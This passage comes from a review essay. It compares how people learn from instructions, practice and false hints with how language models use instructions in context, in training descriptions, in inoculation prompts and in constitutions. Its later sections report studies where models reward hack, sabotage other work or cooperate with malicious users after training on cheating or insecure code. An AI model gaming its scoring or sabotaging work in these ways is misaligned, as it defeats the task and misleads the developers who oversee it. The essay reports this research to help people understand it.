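Over whole blocks, practised rules interfered about twice as much as rules the students had only read. But the students also responded more slowly in the blocks with practice, and this kind of interference tends to grow when people respond slowly. When Wenke and colleagues matched the speeds, the overall difference in interference was no longer significant.

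The two effects differ more reliably in how they change over time. The effect of unused rules was largest in the first four trials, at 27 milliseconds, and faded even when speeds were matched, while the effect of practised rules did not fade. The experiment can't show whether the links for the middle symbols grew strong enough to drown out the others or the students dropped rules they never needed.

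In the earlier task-switching experiments with eight rules, only the rules people had practised drew them towards a particular key. Theeuwes (2015), in *Automatic effects of instructions and practice*, also thinks that eight may have been too many. This fits a common view that unpractised rules depend on working memory, the small store people use to keep things in mind, while practised rules are stored in long-term memory. Wenke and colleagues support this view by citing an experiment in which an extra memory task eliminated the effect of instructed rules. Practised rules seem to depend less on spare working memory.

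### Does the head start last?

If people practise long enough, it may not matter whether anyone told them the rules. van Maanen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Curve of Learning With and Without Instructions*, tested this by fitting a curve to people's response times:

RT = RT₀ + B e^(−αR)

Here *R* is the number of times a person has responded to a picture, RT₀ is the response time they eventually reach, *B* is how much longer they take at the start, and *α* is how fast they improve. Suppose RT₀ is 500 milliseconds and *α* is 0.1 with or without instructions, but instructions cut *B* from 400 to 200 milliseconds. The instructed person begins 200 milliseconds ahead, but after 40 repetitions the lead is under 4 milliseconds. Instructions could help permanently only by lowering RT₀.

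In the first experiment, 100 students learned which pictures went with the left key and which with the right. They learned 2, 4, 8 or 16 rules at a time and responded to each picture 40 times. They got feedback after every response, and in half of the blocks they also read the rules first. With 8 or 16 rules, instructions reduced *B*. Instructions had no clear effect on *α*, and the data favoured equal final speeds with and without instructions by about 6.6 to 1.

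The second experiment used 16 rules, 60 repetitions and separate groups, with 104 people taking part online. This time *B*, which is estimated from the fitted curve, did not reliably differ between the groups, but the early advantage still appeared in the response times themselves. People without instructions were about 170 milliseconds slower over the first ten repetitions, and they made more errors.

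The evidence about the end of learning is also weaker than the first experiment suggests. In the second experiment, people without instructions were still an estimated 82 milliseconds slower over the last ten repetitions, which just missed significance (p = 0.067). Van Maanen and colleagues conclude that instructions have no lasting effect on simple tasks like this one. That may be right, but a real difference of that size would be large for this field, and the experiment hardly rules one out.

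More complex skills may be different. Van Maanen and colleagues cite research on sequences of key presses in which early instructions about how to group the movements still affected performance after several days of practice.

### When the rewards change and the rule doesn't

Instructions can also make people slow to learn from experience. In *Uninstructed Human Responding* (Shimoff, Catania and Matthews, 1981), students earned points by pressing a key, at first only if they pressed slowly. Some had learned to press slowly through shaping, in which the experimenter rewards closer and closer approximations of the target behavior. Others had seen a demonstration and read instructions. The experimenters then relaxed the requirement to press slowly.

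Students who had learned by shaping usually sped up, while those who had learned from instructions usually continued at the same slow rate, even when faster pressing would have earned more points. On one of the two reward schedules, however, faster pressing generally earned no extra points, so the instructed students lost nothing by staying slow and the others gained little by speeding up.

Behaviour analysts call this persistence rule-based insensitivity. Kissi, Harte and colleagues (2020), in *The rule-based insensitivity effect*, reviewed 21 studies of it in adults. In one task, people see "TTT" and choose between "TT%", "T%%" and "%%%". At first they earn points for choosing the option most similar to "TTT", and later, without warning, for choosing the least similar. Researchers test whether people who were given the original rule take longer to change than people who discovered it themselves.

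Only 11 of the relevant studies had an uninstructed group for comparison. In all 11, people who had received the rule stuck more closely to the old behaviour. Kissi and colleagues still call the evidence preliminary, because none of the studies checked whether the uninstructed people had made up similar rules. That seems a minor problem, since such rules should have made the two groups more alike. A bigger problem is that the review counted results by direction, so a tiny difference counted as much as a large one.

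It is also unclear whether these people failed to notice the change or noticed it and obeyed anyway. A student may reasonably think that following the experimenter's instruction matters more than collecting points. Kissi and colleagues mention earlier work suggesting that the effect is less likely when the experimenter is out of the room, so obedience may be part of the explanation.

### A false hint about a mousehole

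An instruction that is wrong from the start is a cleaner test, because people can discover the mistake by trial and error. Doll, Jacobs and colleagues developed such a task for adults in *Instructional control of reinforcement learning* (2009). Decker, Lourenco and colleagues turned it into a game for 30 children, 31 adolescents and 26 adults in *Experiential reward learning outweighs instruction prior to adulthood* (2015).

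Players helped a mouse find cheese behind one of two coloured holes. Each of three pairs of holes appeared 60 times. In two of the pairs, one hole had cheese 70% of the time and the other 30%. Before starting, players read a hint about one of the two 30% holes: "this mousehole has a good chance of containing cheese". Everyone followed the hint at first, but every age group gradually chose the better hole in that pair more often.

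Players then chose, without feedback, between the recommended hole and the other 30% hole. The two were equally bad, so unbiased players should have chosen each about half the time. Adults chose the recommended one 81% of the time, children 61% and adolescents 54%. Only the adults' preference was clearly different from chance. Adults did best on the holes that came without a hint, so these results don't show that younger players are better learners in general.

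Decker and colleagues explain the adults' preference with an equation that Doll and colleagues proposed. A player keeps an estimated value *Q* for each hole and adjusts it after every outcome *r*, which is 1 for cheese and 0 for none:

Q_new = Q + α (r − Q)

The difference in brackets is the prediction error, and *α* is the learning rate. For the recommended hole, a bias term *α*_I enlarges the effect of good outcomes and shrinks the effect of bad ones:

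after cheese: Q_new = Q + α_I α (1 − Q)

after no cheese: Q_new = Q − (α / α_I) Q

For adults, the median learning rate was 0.054 and the median bias was 3.31. Suppose a player starts with *Q* = 0.5. For an ordinary hole, finding cheese raises the value by 0.054 × 0.5 = 0.027, and finding none lowers it by the same amount. For the recommended hole, finding cheese raises the value by 3.31 × 0.027 = 0.089, to 0.589. Finding none lowers it by only 0.027 / 3.31 = 0.008, to 0.492, so one success outweighs about ten failures.

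If the player keeps choosing the recommended hole, the value settles where gains and losses balance on average:

0.3 × α_I × (1 − Q) = 0.7 × Q / α_I

With a bias of 3.31, *Q* settles at about 0.82. The player would treat a hole with cheese 30% of the time as better than one with cheese 70% of the time, however much evidence came in. This overstates the bias, because adults did learn to prefer the better hole in the pair. The medians may not describe any single adult, and Decker and colleagues chose each person's values to fit the final test, not the choices during learning.

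### Wrong values or too much trust?

Perhaps people learn the true values but defer to the hint anyway. Tardiff, Graves and Thompson-Schill (2018) compared this explanation with the biased equation in *The Role of Frontostriatal Systems in Instructed Reinforcement Learning*. In their version, 103 adults chose between Japanese characters after they were falsely told that one of the worst characters was the most likely to be correct. In the final test, the odds of their choosing it over an equally bad character were almost five to one.

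In the model that fitted best, people learn from feedback in the ordinary way, and the recommended option gets a fixed bonus *ρ* when they choose:

value used for choosing = Q + ρ

If *ρ* is 0.3, people treat an option with a true value of 0.3 as if it were worth 0.6. They then value it well above an equally bad option but still below one worth 0.7, which would explain why adults could stop following the hint within its own pair and still show a strong preference for the hinted option later. The bonus model fitted better than the biased equation both during learning and in the final test, although a third model remained a serious alternative during learning.

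The two explanations predict different results when people are told afterwards that the hint was false. If people have learned a distorted value, the correction should help only slowly, because the distorted value remains. If they only add a bonus, the preference should disappear as soon as they stop trusting the hint. An experimenter could test this by retracting the hint just before the final choices.

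Brain imaging suggests that both kinds of correction may occur. In *Instructed knowledge shapes feedback-driven aversive learning in striatum and orbitofrontal cortex*, people learned which of two signals predicted something unpleasant, and then the experimenters told them that the signals had swapped. Responses in the striatum and part of the frontal cortex reversed before anyone had experienced the change. Responses in the amygdala, which is involved in learning about threats, did not reverse in response to the instruction.

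### A false hint in a model's context

When a language model plays such a game within one conversation, the hint and the outcomes are both text in its context. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024) found in *In-Context Learning Agents Are Asymmetric Belief Updaters* that a model playing reward games learned more from outcomes that were better than expected than from worse ones. The asymmetry disappeared when the prompt didn't imply that the model was making the choices. This resembles the bias in the mousehole equation, but it arose without any hint.

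In the button game that Schmied and colleagues gave to Gemma2, the model had almost the opposite problem to people. The instruction was sound, but the model often ignored it and chose buttons that had already given high rewards. Neither study gave a model a false instruction followed by feedback that contradicted it.

The mousehole game would be easy to adapt. The prompt would recommend one of two equally bad options and then list outcomes for both. Researchers would measure

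hint effect = [ln P(recommended) − ln P(rival)] with the hint − the same difference without it

after 0, 10 and 50 outcomes. If the hint works like a fixed bonus, the effect should be there from the start and stay about the same size. If it distorts how the model uses feedback, the effect should be absent at first and grow. A last line retracting the hint would show whether the effect can be undone at once.

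The effect of a hint is easier to isolate in models than in people. A person who believes the hint chooses the recommended option more often and so sees different evidence from someone who doesn't. Researchers can show a model the same outcomes in both conditions, so any difference must come from the hint.

### Training on a description

Developers can also put an instruction into the weights by training a model on text that describes a behaviour, without any examples of it. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 and LLaMA models on descriptions of invented chatbots, such as one called Pangolin that answers in German. When they later prompted a model to reply as Pangolin, without repeating the description, it could answer in German. This worked only when the training data stated the same facts in many wordings, and it worked better in larger models.

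Meinke and Evans (2023), in *Tell, don't show*, tested what happens when descriptions and examples disagree. A model might get many weather reports that follow one pattern, along with a general statement that implies another. The models' predictions shifted towards the logical consequences of the statements, even when the examples supported a different prediction. But the shifts were small, and the examples still had most of the influence. The shifts increased surprisingly little between models with 330 million and 175 billion parameters.

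Later studies found larger effects on behaviour that matters for safety. In *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented documents that discussed whether Claude exploits flaws in how its work is scored, but contained no demonstrations. Training on documents that said Claude does this made models more likely to do it, and training on documents that said the opposite made them less likely. Further training with developers' usual methods removed the most serious cases but did not eliminate the effect.

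Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, varied such text much earlier, while 6.9-billion-parameter models were first learning to predict language. Adding more documents about well-behaved AI systems lowered the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training reduced the difference but didn't remove it.

These results seem to conflict with those of Cook and colleagues, whose models learned almost nothing useful from the bare text of computer programs. The tasks may explain the difference. A model that reads about Pangolin can already write German and only has to connect the name with that ability, whereas running an unfamiliar program means carrying out a new series of steps. Descriptions may work well for selecting behaviour a model already has but poorly for building new procedures.

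### Instructions that are present during training

An instruction can also affect what a model learns from examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to some unrelated questions, such as what it would do with great power. Training on the same kind of code did not have this effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The request made the flawed code an appropriate response, so the examples were weaker evidence that the model should behave badly in general.

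Inoculation prompting uses this deliberately. During training, developers add an instruction that asks for the behaviour they don't want the model to learn, and remove the instruction afterwards. In one experiment in *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025), all the training answers were in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English once the instruction was removed.

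They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training has less to correct. The mathematics supports this. When training raises the probability *p* of a word, the push on that word's score is

1 − p

Suppose that a Spanish word has a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.95 with it. The push is then 0.99 without the instruction and 0.05 with it, or about 20 times weaker. The instruction leaves the capitals as surprising as before, so the model still learns them. The same principle applies in the mousehole equation, where a learner who already expects cheese changes little on finding it.

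A result in a second paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), fits this explanation. Instructions that were better at producing the unwanted behaviour before training were also better at preventing the model from learning it.

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) tested the method under more realistic conditions in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. Their models learned to cheat on programming tasks that Anthropic had used in real training, and then began to sabotage other work and cooperate with malicious users. Telling the models during training that cheating was acceptable made them generalise less from cheating to this wider misbehaviour, which fell by 75% to 90%, although they still cheated on over 99% of the tasks.

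One weakness of the method is that a model which has learned to do something when asked may do it again when a later prompt asks for it or merely resembles the training prompt.

### A constitution as training material

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. An earlier version was mostly a list of separate principles. The new one explains why Claude should behave in certain ways and keeps a few firm rules for cases where a mistake could be disastrous. Claude uses the document to produce training data, including conversations where the constitution is relevant and rankings of possible answers.

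Anthropic's argument for explaining rules is about what a model infers from them. If training makes a model recommend professional help whenever someone mentions their feelings, even when this doesn't help the person, the model might learn that it is the kind of system that protects itself first, and act on that elsewhere. The results on insecure code make this plausible, since training on a narrow behaviour also affected behaviour elsewhere, and stating a reason for the narrow behaviour prevented this.

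The announcement argues for this but reports no experiment comparing explanations with bare rules. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which describes an older method, gives some support for training on written principles in general. The researchers had a model criticise and revise its own answers according to a list of principles, then trained it on the results. The model became less harmful without becoming more evasive. But the principles were short and barely explained, so the study can't show what adding reasons contributes.

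Good behaviour by current Claude models isn't enough to show that explanations matter, because the models also learn from many examples and from ratings of their answers. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same examples, giving one copy the rules with their explanations and the other only the rules. It would then compare the copies on cases that the rules don't mention, or where following a rule literally would defeat its purpose. If explanations matter in the way Anthropic expects, the two copies should behave differently in these cases.

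### Is context like working memory?

A model's context partly resembles human working memory, and its weights partly resemble practised skill. A rule in the context stops influencing the model when someone deletes the text, and a rule that people have only read loses its influence within a few dozen trials if they never use it. Training and practice have effects that last after the instruction is gone.

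An unused rule in a language model's context doesn't fade by itself, and the context holds far more than a person can keep in mind. Applying a rule also doesn't change the model's weights, whereas Monsell and Graham's participants kept traces of rules they had used only four times.

The comparison of weights with skill is even weaker, because weights hold what people would keep in several kinds of long-term memory, including facts, habits and skills. A model trained on a description of Pangolin, for example, has something in its weights that it has never practised, which is more like remembering a manual than knowing how to ride a bicycle.

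A memory test could show how well the first half of the comparison holds. Researchers would train one copy of a model to follow a rule and give another copy the same rule in its context, making sure that both follow it equally well. They would then fill both contexts with other rules to remember. If context works like human working memory, the copy with the original rule in its context should become much worse at following it than the trained copy.
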